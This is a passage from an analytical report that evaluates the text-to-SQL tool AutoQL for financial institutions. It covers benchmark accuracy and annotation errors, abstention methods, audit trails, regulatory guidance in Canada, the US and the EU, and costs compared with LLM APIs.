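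Researchers have also tested small models like Chata's. *LuthorSQL* (2026) describes one that writes each query in a single pass. It scored 68.03% on BIRD's hidden test, with 77% on simple questions and 44% on the hardest group. *FinStat2SQL* (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model for Vietnamese financial statements. The model beat GPT-4o mini, a general model of the time, but still answered only 61.33% of questions correctly. AutoQL may do much better than either, because Chata trains each model for one database and keeps correcting it, but nobody has published results that would show this.

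### Errors in the benchmarks

The benchmarks' own answers are often wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the 498 BIRD examples they checked and 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples that had public reference queries. An AI agent looked for problems, and SQL experts made the final decision on each one. XLANG Lab has updated the Spider reference queries since the audit, so the Spider figure may no longer hold.

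In one BIRD example, the question is about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that also includes kindergarten. In a Spider example about the weather near a certain location, the reference query swaps latitude and longitude. In both cases, a system that wrote the correct query would be marked wrong if its results differed from those of the reference query.

The auditors also counted ambiguous questions and mistaken hints as errors, so their results don't mean that half of the reference queries are wrong. In the fully corrected version of the same BIRD examples, experts changed 26.5% of the queries. Even so, when the auditors corrected 100 examples and retested 16 systems, scores changed by between −7% and +31% relative to the originals, and some systems moved nine places in the rankings. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. In Kensho's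 test, CHESS scored no more than 35.6% on the questions about accounts. A high score on general questions, even with corrected answers, is weak evidence that a system will do well on a financial database full of codes.

Google researchers Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) found the same problem using a different method. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, they concluded that flawed reference answers caused over two-thirds of a system's apparent failures on three benchmarks.

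Other mistakes in marking make systems look better than they are. Two queries with different meanings can return the same result by coincidence, as the two `status` conditions did for Alder's trades. In one example from *SpotIt* (2025), the task is to count the male patients who had a test between 1995 and 1997, were later diagnosed with Behçet's disease and did not stay in hospital. The reference query and a model's query both return 2, but they are not equivalent, because the examination table can contain several rows for one patient. Zhu and colleagues report an average false-positive rate of 32.8% for this kind of marking, where a false positive is a wrong query that passes.

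Some of these errors raise the measured accuracy and others lower it, so an execution accuracy of 82% doesn't mean that 18% of a system's answers are wrong. On the corrected tests, which are more trustworthy, the best systems do about as well as trained people on questions like BIRD's. This weakens any argument that LLMs are inherently too inaccurate for database work. But Kensho's results are a reason not to assume the same accuracy on a financial database that nobody has prepared for the model.

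### Declining to answer

A system that can detect its doubtful answers can withhold them. Researchers call this *selective prediction*, and much recent work on text-to-SQL concerns how to detect such answers.

Venkat and Anjali studied a system from their own company, Numberz.ai, that gives each answer a confidence score and, based on that score, shows the answer, shows it with a warning or withholds it. The designers had set the score's weights by judgement. When GPT-5.1 answered 1,534 BIRD questions, the system withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. The score also ranked answers poorly. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one scored higher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

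Nearly all the useful information in the score came from having the model answer each question five times and comparing the results, so Venkat and Anjali wrote a simpler rule. The system shows the answer if at least four of the five results agree with the one the user would see and no other check fails. If three agree, it adds a warning, and if two or fewer agree, it withholds the answer. They fixed the rule before testing it on 1,034 questions from Spider. The share of correct answers withheld fell from 49.0% under the old score to 8.8%. Of the answers shown without a warning, 4.3% were wrong, compared with 7.4% of all the answers. A language model marked the answers, and people checked only ten of the Spider ones.

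A deterministic system would need a different random seed for each attempt, or every answer would get a perfect score for agreement. More basically, *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) points out that a model can give the same wrong answer very consistently, and reports better results from a second model that compares the question with the SQL.

Venkat and Anjali found mixed evidence on such checkers. The reviewing model built into their system was worse than agreement at ranking answers. A model asked directly for the probability that an answer was right did better when they averaged its estimate with the agreement score. The combination probably worked because the two methods catch somewhat different mistakes.

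Alrashed and colleagues tested two ways of checking a query without knowing the right answer. In the first, a model translates the SQL back into English and compares the translation with the user's question. For the query at the start of this section, the translation might be "the total of all Client A's trades agreed in March, whatever their status", which would make the missing condition easier to notice. In the second, a model creates a small database, works out what the answer should be and checks whether the query returns it. Together the methods flagged 64% of the errors made by a leading system.

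To see what a checker like that could do, suppose a tool answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The checker withholds 64 of the 100 wrong answers. Suppose it also withholds 5% of the right ones, or 45:

```
shown to users:   855 right + 36 wrong  =  891
coverage:         891 / 1,000           =  89.1%
accuracy:         855 / 891             =  96.0%
```

Accuracy on answered questions rises from 90% to 96%, but 109 questions go unanswered. The result depends heavily on the assumed 5%. A checker that rejected a third of the right answers, roughly as Numberz.ai's original score did on BIRD, would make the tool tiresome to use.

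A tool can also pass doubtful questions to another system instead of refusing them. LuthorSQL's small model passes about half of all questions to a slower LLM agent. Chata could do something similar, but the user would then get some answers from the kind of generative system that Chata warns against in its publicity.

Any system should refuse questions that rest on a false assumption or ask for data that doesn't exist. *PremiseSQL* (2026) grades three things separately on such questions: whether the system refrains from writing misleading SQL, whether it recognizes that the question is flawed, and whether it identifies the flaw. AutoQL's documented behaviour covers only the first. A pilot should include such questions, because a test with only answerable questions can't show whether a system declines when it should.

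Published error rates for systems that abstain depend on who decides what counts as an error. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) lists five reasons an answer may not match the reference, only one of which is that the answer is wrong. The others include a defective reference query and a question that doesn't settle the point on which the system's query and the reference query differ. If Chata ever publishes an accuracy figure, customers should ask how it handled such cases.

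### Errors over several steps

Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov argue that small error rates become serious in longer workflows. If each step is 95% accurate, they write, accuracy falls to 85.7% over three steps and 59.9% over ten. The arithmetic is right:

```
0.95^3   =  0.857
0.95^10  =  0.599
```

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that any single error spoils the final result and that nobody checks anything along the way. Real errors often share a cause. If a tool applies the wrong definition of "total", it may get every step that uses totals wrong and all the others right. If the steps always fail together, a workflow of any length is right 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, accuracy falls to 85% over three steps and 50% over ten. The analysts' figure for ten steps is therefore one of many possible values between 50%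 and 95%.

Checking each step also makes a workflow more accurate. If a checker catches 64% of the errors at each step, as in Google's test, and someone corrects those errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1.8%. A ten-step workflow is then right about 83% of the time instead of 60%.

The only property of the system in the analysts' formula is its error rate, so the calculation applies equally to a deterministic system that translates 95% of questions correctly, although they present it as a problem with generative AI. It also applies to coverage. If an AI agent asks AutoQL ten questions and each has an 87–95% chance of returning data, the chance that all ten do is between 25% and 60%, again assuming independence. At least the agent can see when it receives no data, and can reword the question or ask a person for help.

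Determinism changes how the errors are distributed. Suppose a company runs 100 different monthly reports, each with ten steps that are 95% accurate. If the errors are random and independent, about 40 reports will contain a mistake each month, and it will be a different 40 the next month. If the system is deterministic, the same 40 or so will be wrong every month, as long as the same queries still suit the data. With random errors, the finance team has to check all 100 reports every month. With a deterministic system, it can check them all once, have the faulty queries corrected, and check again only when the model, the database or a definition changes. This is probably the best argument for Chata's design for routine reports, though it helps much less with a question that someone asks only once.

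## Audit trails and what financial regulators require

Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov use "full audit trail" for both Chata's query logs and the ability to reproduce any result on demand. They add that a customer can prove exactly how the system computed a number. These claims run together four things that a system can provide separately:

| | Question it answers | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Who asked what, and which query ran? | A record of each question and query |
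| Reproduction | Can someone get the same figure again? | The query, and the data as it stood at the time |
| Explanation | Why did the model choose this query? | Some insight into the model's choice |
| Validation | Is the query right? | An answer that somebody worked out separately |

### What AutoQL records

According to *FAQs*, AutoQL logs the user's question, the user ID, the generated SQL and whether the query succeeded. Companies that have built AutoQL into their software can read these records in an online portal or fetch them through Chata's API. They can also store each query with the charts the user saw.

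The database keeps a second record. Vertica's guide shows how to list the queries that AutoQL has sent, sorted by start time. AutoQL connects with a database username entered during project setup, so this log probably shows that shared account rather than the person who asked the question. A bank would have to match the two logs to see who ran each query and when.

This is good logging, and it covers the first row of the table. But *FAQs* doesn't list the version of the language model or a dated copy of the data among the logged fields. The success status is also easy to misread. It presumably means only that the query returned data, as in Chata's 87–95% figure, so the query that wrongly included Client A's cancelled trade would have been logged as a success.

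### Reproducing a figure

Suppose that someone at the broker reported Client A's March total as 180,000 on 1 April, the day before the late cancellation in the earlier example reached the database. In September, an auditor asks where the 180,000 came from and finds this query in the log:

```
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM trades
WHERE client = 'Client A'
  AND status <> 'cancelled'
  AND trade_date >= '2026-03-01'
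  AND trade_date <  '2026-04-01';
```

The auditor runs it on two versions of the table:

| Version of the data | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 April | 180,000 |
| September | 130,000 |

The first result matches the report, and comparing the two versions shows which trade changed status. The auditor needed only the stored query and the data from 1 April. Nobody had to run the language model again, so it doesn't matter whether the query came from AutoQL, an LLM with a high temperature or a human analyst.

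Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov write that most general-purpose LLM tools have "no satisfying answer" when someone asks how they computed a number. This criticism is fair for an LLM that writes a figure straight into its reply, but wrong for a tool that saves the SQL its LLM writes, because that tool can explain how it computed a number just as AutoQL can.

A dated copy doesn't have to mean copying the whole database every day. Some databases can keep the old version of each row when it changes, and the SQL standard has a clause for reading the table as it stood at an earlier time:

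```
FROM trades FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-04-01 17:00:00'
```

The claim that compliance teams can reproduce any output is true only for customers who keep a history of their data. Customers have to switch this history on before the data changes, and Chata's query log can't replace a missing history.

Relative dates can also change a stored query's result. If a translator turns "last month" into a calculation from today's date, the query will total August when the auditor runs it in September, so the record must also include the original run date. Dvorackova (2026) argues in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that AI systems are hard to reproduce because their behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on nondeterministic models.

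### What a deterministic translator adds

An answer from a text-to-SQL tool involves two steps, and replaying each one takes different materials:

```
question  ->  query     the same model version and settings
query     ->  figure    the stored query and the dated data
```

Any tool that saves its queries allows the second step, and a deterministic translator also allows the first. An auditor can re-enter the question from 1 April and check that the model writes the same query that appears in the log, which would help if someone suspected that the log was wrong or had been edited. With an LLM that samples its output, a different query on the second attempt would not show whether the log was accurate.

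Replaying the translation is probably more useful for finding faults than for audits, because a repeatable error is easier to trace and fix. An LLM running in deterministic mode offers the same benefit if the bank keeps the model's weights. If the bank uses a provider's hosted model instead, the provider may have withdrawn the old version.

Chata's customers face a milder form of that problem. According to Vertica's guide, Chata's team tracks the versions of its language models internally, but none of the documented log fields links a query to a version. To replay a question from two years ago, a bank would need Chata to identify the model that was running at the time and still have a copy of it. The bank would also need any filters the user had locked, the user's access rights and the list of client names from that time. A bank that wants to be able to replay old queries should ask Chata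 to include a version number in every log entry and to specify in the contract how long it will keep old models.

### Explaining and checking the query

"Explanation" can refer to the query or to the model. The SQL shows how the database arrived at a figure, so anyone who can read it can see that the 750,000 for Alder in October counts trades by trade date. The SQL doesn't show why the network chose `trade_date` over `settlement_date`, and running the model again produces the same choice without explaining it.

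Determinism makes it easier to test how a model responds to wording. A tester can change the question one word at a time and see when the column changes. If "settled trades in October" produces `trade_date` and "trades that settled in October" produces `settlement_date`, the tester learns that phrasing affects which column the model chooses, but not how the model works inside.

An auditor who wants to know what a total includes usually needs to read only the SQL. Why the model generated that SQL matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the model with questions whose answers nobody will check.

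Validation needs a person who knows what the question should mean and can check the query against that meaning. The log supplies real questions to check, but none of its documented fields records whether anyone has checked them. Users can report errors through AutoQL's "Report a Problem" button, but only the errors they notice. The total of 180,000 in the previous section was wrong because it included a trade already marked as cancelled, yet a bank could have a complete log and reproduce that figure every time.

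### Canada's guideline

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers the risks of using models. It defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including machine learning, that processes input data to generate results. AutoQL's trained network fits that description. When consultation respondents complained that the definition was too broad, OSFI replied that the breadth was intentional.

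Each institution rates the risk of its own models, and only those with more than negligible risk go into its inventory and through the whole process. A bank might rate a query tool as negligible risk if staff use it to look up contact details, but it would struggle to justify that rating if the tool supplied figures for a regulatory report.

OSFI expects the institution to record the following for each model in the inventory: the version, the date it went into use, the data sources, the approved uses, the known limitations, and who reviewed and approved it. The documentation should also cover how to set up and run the model and what it assumes. Someone independent of the developers has to review whether the design is sound and the model works as intended. The reviewer also considers whether people can explain the model's outputs well enough for their purpose. The required level of explanation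 depends on factors such as the model's autonomy and its effect on customers.

AutoQL's usual process would meet only part of this. Chata, the developer, runs the tests before delivery itself, so a bank would need a separate review, perhaps during the pilot.

Retraining would also need attention, because it changes a neural network's parameters, and OSFI lists parameter changes among the events that should prompt a review. OSFI also expects approval before a change goes live. AutoQL's "sandbox" suits this well, since customers can try a model on their own database before giving users access. But Vertica's guide also describes Chata deploying platform changes "dynamically" to customers' environments when needed. The guide doesn't make clear whether these changes include retrained models. If they do, a Canadian bank would want control over the timing.

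Institutions asked OSFI for more lenient treatment of outside suppliers and mostly didn't get it. Some wanted a grace period to validate a supplier's update after it went live. OSFI refused, although it lets institutions have an exceptions policy for limited uses. Others asked what to do about suppliers who won't share documentation, and OSFI left it to each institution to obtain enough documentation. Chata has not published how its corpus generator works or how AutoQL measures its confidence, so a bank that considered the tool risky would probably have to get those details privately.

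### United States guidance

Many papers on AI in banking cite SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance on model risk, but the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from managing model risk badly.

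It is surprisingly hard to tell whether AutoQL falls within this guidance. Three parts of the text pull in different directions:

- The Federal Reserve excludes "deterministic rule-based processes and software" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Chata's use of the word "deterministic" might suggest that AutoQL qualifies, but its translator is a trained network and not a set of rules.
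- The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving, and includes other AI models. Chata's publicity contrasts its product with generative AI. On that description, this exclusion doesn't apply either.
- A model, under the guidance, turns data into "quantitative estimates". AutoQL's network produces a query, and the database then adds up numbers, which is closer to the simple arithmetic that the regulators exclude.

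A bank could reasonably argue for either answer, and the third point may well exclude AutoQL from the guidance. The choice makes little practical difference, because the Federal Reserve expects banks to use their general risk management to determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

If a bank treats AutoQL as a model, it validates it by assessing whether the design is sound, comparing outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it as conditions change. For a query tool, the closest equivalent to a real outcome is the answer from a query that an analyst wrote independently. The Federal Reserve applies the same principles to suppliers' products, even when the supplier keeps its code secret, and expects a bank to document and evaluate any customization. Chata builds a model for each database, so good results at one bank would be weak evidence about the model at another.

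The gap for generative AI lasted about half a year. On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC takes the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and uses it for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. The framework applies mostly to generative AI and agents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, but it does show what examiners may ask about.

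The OCC suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong, how much it can do on its own and how closely people supervise it, more than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By that standard, a read-only query tool is fairly safe as long as a person looks at its answers, whether or not it is deterministic. It becomes riskier if another company's AI agent acts on the figures without anyone checking them.

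### The EU's AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" uses, which in finance include assessing an individual's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. Totalling a corporate client's trades isn't one of them. A bank that used AutoQL's answers to decide on personal loans would need to check whether those duties applied, although the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work and don't profile people.

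Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems need automatic event logs, technical documentation, human oversight and enough transparency for users to interpret the output. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

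### Whether regulation requires identical outputs

Khatchadourian and Franco, whose IBM experiment found that several models repeated their SQL exactly, treat repeatability as a legal matter. Khatchadourian and Franco write that "audit requirements mandate reproducibility over raw capability" and that regulators demand proof that repeated runs give identical outputs. They cite no rule for the second statement. The rules and guidance above come closest to it in these places:

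| Text | Nearest wording on repeatability |
|---|---|
| OSFI's guideline | Institutions should have "repeatable practices" for developing models |
| OSFI's replies to comments | Reviews should assess reproducibility between development data and production data |
| US guidance of April 2026 | Validation assesses whether a model is reliable and performs as expected |
| OCC's examiner framework | Banks may adapt their checks to a system's "non-determinism" |
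| EU AI Act | High-risk systems must perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

None of these requires the same output every time. OSFI's "repeatable" describes how people build a model, and the EU's "consistently" refers to a level of performance. The OCC's framework counts most directly against the IBM reading because it lets banks adapt to non-determinism, which examiners would have no reason to allow if they expected identical outputs. Morrison Foerster also reports that banks may set monitoring thresholds based on a system's expected variability.

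For support, Khatchadourian and Franco quote the Financial Stability Board on "consistent and traceable decision-making", the Bank for International Settlements on "clear accountability across the AI lifecycle", and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission on "proper documentation of AI system outcomes". Traceability, accountability and documentation are about records and responsibility, and a bank can have all three with a system whose output varies. "Consistent" comes closer to ruling out such a system, but it could just mean treating similar customers alike. The paper later quotes the Board's position as "consistent and predictable", so it's risky to rely on the exact wording. The Board and the Bank for International Settlements also work through national authorities and don't write rules that bind individual banks.

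The paper's tests are less strict than its account of the law. Its measure of consistency requires every character to match, but its separate check on SQL results accepts a total within 5% of the known one. For Alder's 750,000, anything from 712,500 to 787,500 would pass. The paper justifies the margin as an auditing convention for what counts as material. That is reasonable, but the convention also suggests that auditors care about more than whether two outputs are identical.

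A weaker version of their argument is sound. Banks sometimes have to reconstruct a decision months or years later, and the IBM system's logs of prompts, outputs, model settings and document versions would help. For text-to-SQL, the stored query and dated data already provide most of what a bank needs to do this. Repeatability also reduces the work of validation, as in the earlier case of the monthly reports.

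So a bank may have good reasons to want identical answers, but these rules give little support to the investors' first premise, that regulated finance *needs* them. A rule for a particular kind of report could still be stricter.

### How banks are dealing with generative AI

US regulators left generative AI out of their April guidance while banks were still working out how to handle it. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) described banks as racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots. The OCC promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance.

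By June, bank examiners had begun to raise AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that its members' examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). A month later, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing six unnamed sources, that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

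All of this evidence is about supervisors, and it's hard to know whether banks insist on repeatable output in practice. Banks rarely publish how they test generative systems before using them, or how often those systems fail.

OSFI's consultation on its draft closed in March 2024. Some respondents had hundreds of models and thought validating them all would be onerous. Others found it hard to validate suppliers' products that relied on secret techniques and large, changing sets of outside training data. Respondents also asked whether low-risk uses, such as having ChatGPT summarize a document, could be exempt from the requirements for critical models. OSFI left each institution to judge how risky its uses were and added that its principles don't vary with the type of algorithm.

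A bank under OSFI's supervision must therefore review a query tool even if its supplier calls it deterministic. Chata's smaller model may still be easier to review than a general-purpose LLM, since it covers one database and a reviewer can repeat any test exactly. How much easier depends on what Chata is willing to show the reviewer.

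## Cost and competition

A small model is cheaper to run and easier to review. The lower running cost supports the last premise in the investors' case, that Chata's system costs far less than a generative one. But that premise is about what Chata spends to answer a question, and at the reported prices, customers often pay more for AutoQL than they would in fees for a large language model.

### Why a small model can run on a CPU

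A model's parameters sit in the computer's memory, and the processor normally reads all of them each time the model writes a token. It does about one multiplication and one addition with each. For a model with N parameters, stored in two bytes apiece:

```
operations per token  =  2 × N
bytes read per token  =  2 × N
seconds per token     =  bytes read / memory speed
```

Very roughly, a server CPU can read 300 GB per second from memory and a high-end GPU 3,000 GB. The query for Alder's trades is about 60 tokens long, so the reading alone would take:

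| Parameters | Size in memory | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.2 GB | 0.04 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 3.2 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 400 billion | 800 GB | 160 seconds | 16 seconds |

A model of 800 GB doesn't fit on one such GPU, so operators split it across ten or more, which read their shares at the same time. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which read only some of their parameters for each token. But even if the 160 seconds fell to 16, that would be a long wait for one short query.

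The model also has to process the prompt before it writes anything, and in this step the arithmetic usually takes longer than reading the model's weights from memory. A general-purpose LLM needs the schema in its prompt. A model with eight billion parameters does about 48 trillion operations to process a 3,000-token prompt. That takes 16 seconds on a CPU that does three trillion operations a second, and a tenth of a second on a GPU that does 500 trillion.

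Chata's model learned the schema in training, so it may need to read little more than the question. With 20 tokens and 100 million parameters, that is four billion operations, or about a thousandth of a second on the same CPU. (Chata has not published the size of its models, and 100 million is only a guess.)

None of this depends on determinism. Chata's small model would run just as well on a CPU if it picked its tokens at random, although BetaKit credited the company's use of CPUs to its deterministic approach. Ordinary LLMs also run on CPUs if they are small enough. The chip designer Arm reports that a server processor from 2019 can run models of up to eight billion parameters within 100 milliseconds (presumably per token), a common target for interactive use. With large models, determinism usually adds to the cost because most methods for making their output repeatable slow them down.

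More AI work may be moving to CPUs anyway. The software company Red Hat argues that systems built from tool calls and small specialized models need relatively more CPU capacity than a chatbot does. It cites Intel, which sells CPUs, as saying that training uses one CPU for every eight GPUs, while some agent systems use as many as four CPUs for every GPU.

GPUs aren't always the expensive choice, because a GPU can read a model's parameters once for a whole batch of requests, which spreads its cost over many users. A provider with millions of customers can keep its GPUs busy enough to benefit from this, but a bank that rents GPUs for its own staff often can't, so the bank has the most to save by switching to a small model on a CPU.

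### What the 0.2% figure leaves out

Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov report Chata's claim that its production costs are "roughly 0.2%" of a generative system's, which sounds like a typical result. Numeum's directory words the claim as "up to 99.8% lower", which makes the same figure the best case. Neither version identifies the generative system or its workload.

The missing baseline makes a large difference. If 500 people at a company each ask 20 questions on 250 working days, they ask 2.5 million questions a year, or about one every three seconds during an eight-hour day. A cloud server with four processor cores could probably handle that load if the model is as small as assumed above. At an assumed rent of $0.20 an hour, the server costs $1,752 a year. That would be 0.2% of the alternative's cost only if the alternative cost $876,000 a year, or 35 cents a question.

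A company could spend that much by running four eight-GPU servers nonstop for a year, which would cost about $841,000 at an assumed $24 an hour per server. But 10,000 questions a day should need far less hardware. The 0.2% figure is plausible compared with an oversized or very heavily used GPU system, but much less plausible compared with an LLM billed by the token.

"Production costs" also seems to leave out the work of building each customer's model and installing the software. Vertica assigns the installation to the customer's own cloud administrators. If two Chata employees spent the whole three-month pilot on one model, at $10,000 a month each, their time would cost $60,000, enough to pay for the server for 34 years. Retraining and maintenance would add to that cost.

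An LLM-based system needs preparation too. Kensho's financial experts spent one to three weeks on each database for FLINT. Running a given query on the database costs the same with either kind of system, so the percentage saving is smaller on the whole service than on translation alone.

Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov think the difference would be significant "even discounted" and suggest that buyers test this by asking every vendor what it would cost to run queries for 500 users and for 2,000. This is better than asking for a percentage because the vendor has to state the workload.

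### What a customer would pay

According to Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov, Chata's prices start at US$15,000 for a trial or a small model, plus US$0.05 per "outcome". The 500 users above would generate US$125,000 a year in usage fees, and the first year would cost at least US$140,000. Prices in the TELUS listing also start at $0.05 per query, with a one-year commitment and a possible implementation fee. That version runs in the customer's cloud, so the customer would presumably pay for the server as well.

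The cost of running the same load on an LLM depends on how many tokens each question takes. The table below assumes either light or heavy questions. A light question takes 3,000 input tokens, for the schema, definitions and some examples, and 300 output tokens. A heavy question takes 20,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, because the schema is large and the model reasons at length or checks its first attempt.

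The prices for GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini come from Franzen's list in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). The prices for the two newer OpenAI models come from ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* and *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed*, both dated 18 November 2026.

| System | Price per million tokens, input / output | 2.5 million light questions | 2.5 million heavy questions |
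|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1,125 | $8,750 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak hours | $0.30 / $1.20 | $3,150 | $24,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from January 2027 | $1.50 / $7.50 | $16,875 | $131,250 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $22,500 | $175,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $90,000 | $700,000 |
| AutoQL, usage fees only | $0.05 per outcome | $125,000 | $125,000 |

For light questions, all five LLMs cost less than AutoQL, and GPT-6 Luna costs less than a hundredth as much. For heavy questions, AutoQL is cheaper than the two strongest models and slightly cheaper than Gemini.

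Providers also give a discount when many prompts begin with the same text, such as the schema, because they can reuse earlier calculations. For GPT-6.2 Sol, the discount lowers the price of that input from $2 to $0.10. If 18,000 of the 20,000 input tokens qualified, the model's bill for the heavy questions would fall from $175,000 to $89,500, below AutoQL's again. The same kind of reuse made some models' answers less repeatable in the experiment described earlier, so a bank might have to choose between the discount and identical output.

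LLM prices are also falling. Franzen reports that GPT-6 Sol cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI called the new price permanent. OpenAI also says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its newest models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. But heavy use can still be expensive. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget on coding assistants within four months and then capped each employee's use, according to Shaastra, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Coding assistants process far more text than a typical database question requires.

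This comparison is unfair to Chata in one respect. Token fees cover only the model, and a bank would still need a chat window, access controls, logs and alerts. The price of a finished product is a better comparison. Actian's *AI Analyst* costs $499 a month for 100 quick messages, 5 deep ones and 25 for data stewards. Its larger plan costs $1,699 and includes 500 quick messages. If the full price is assigned to quick messages, each costs about $5 on the first plan and $3.40 on the second, so AutoQL's five cents looks very cheap. However, neither Actian plan is meant for 2.5 million questions a year, and a large customer would presumably negotiate.

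The usage fees also depend on what Chata counts. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov call the unit an "outcome", TELUS calls it a "trained model query", and Chata calls it an "API call" in its *FAQs*. If an outcome is a question that returns data, Chata's expected success rate of 87–95% would reduce the usage fees to between $108,750 and $118,750. If every check by an automatic alert counts, one alert that runs every five minutes would cost $5,256 a year. A buyer should have the unit defined in the contract.

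Charging by use favours companies whose staff rarely use the tool, and such companies are common. Watson reports that 87% of North American enterprises have adopted self-service analytics software but that active usage has stalled at about 26%. If 26% of the 500 users asked their 20 questions a day and the rest asked none, AutoQL's usage fees would be $32,500. For a small team, though, the opening fee adds a lot to the cost of each question. A team that asked 25,000 questions in the first year would pay $16,250 in total, or 65 cents per question.

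Accuracy probably matters more than any of these prices. At this volume, a system that gets one more question in a hundred wrong than another gives 25,000 more wrong answers a year. If each one takes $5 of staff time to sort out, the total would equal all of AutoQL's usage fees. GPT-6 Luna is by far the cheapest option in the table, but it was also the worst of the four models at revealing ambiguity in the rental-price experiment. Nobody has published the error rates that would show whether AutoQL is accurate enough to justify its higher price.

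### Other ways to get consistent answers

At least one other company, Quarrio, sells nearly the same combination. Its system runs on CPUs and answers questions in ordinary language, and the company describes it as deterministic. According to Intellyx's *Quarrio* (2026), the system builds an *ontology*, a map of the concepts a business uses and how they relate. It uses this map to determine, for example, whether "default" means a missed loan payment, as it would at a bank, or a standard component, as it would at a manufacturer. If the results are ambiguous, the system can try other wordings, ask the user for clarification or answer "I don't know". Intellyx says Quarrio isn't a client, but its short profile contains no measurements.

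Larger companies tend to fix the definitions and let an LLM handle the language. Snowflake and Databricks, which run cloud databases, and dbt Labs, whose software prepares data for analysis, all offer a *semantic layer*. This is a central store of business definitions that sits between the database and the tools people use. In simplified form, the broker's rule for a client's total might look like this:

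```
metric:     client total
calculate:  SUM(amount)
from:       trades
where:      status <> 'cancelled'
date:       trade_date
```

When someone asks in April for Client A's total last month, the LLM only has to choose the metric, the client and the month. Ordinary software then writes the SQL from the metric's definition, and the database returns 130,000. The LLM's output can vary in far fewer ways than if it wrote the whole query. It can still choose the wrong metric, for instance if the broker has another one for settled trades, and the layer can't calculate a metric that nobody has defined.

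Watson goes further and describes the semantic layer as "guaranteeing every query returns an answer you can trust". He cites a 2023 test by data.world, which sells software built on knowledge graphs. In that test, ChatGPT's accuracy on a company database rose from 16% to 54% when it had a knowledge graph, which is similar to Quarrio's ontology. As in Kensho's test, preparation helped a lot, but almost half the answers were still wrong. The model is three years old, so today's accuracy could be much higher with or without the graph.

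Watson expects companies to add a "context layer" that searches messages and documents for knowledge nobody has written down as a rule. It might learn from a Slack conversation that "Big Apple accounts" means large customers in New York. This would help with slang but could make answers less repeatable, because a new message can change how the LLM interprets the same question even if the database and definitions haven't changed.

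Companies can also let an LLM write freely and check its output with fixed rules. The broker's software might reject any query that changes data, uses a column that doesn't exist or totals trades without excluding cancelled ones. Toback argues in *Deterministic AI Guardrails*, published on a Duke University site, that most serious AI systems already work this way and that only the name is new. Such rules catch only the errors that somebody anticipated, and they don't make the LLM consistent, because different queries can pass. For example, the queries behind both of the earlier totals for Alder in October, 750,000 by trade date and 850,000 by settlement date, would pass all three rules.

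Salesforce is moving towards fixed steps in Agentforce, its product for building AI agents. In an article for the automation company Zapier, Replogle reports that Salesforce executives had less confidence in large language models than a year earlier and were shifting to more predictable, rule-based automation. Replogle similarly recommends having AI interpret a request and fixed logic act on it. Zapier sells software for building such workflows, so the advice suits its business. Fixed steps make the action predictable once the model has interpreted a message, but the model can still set off different actions if it interprets the same message in different ways.

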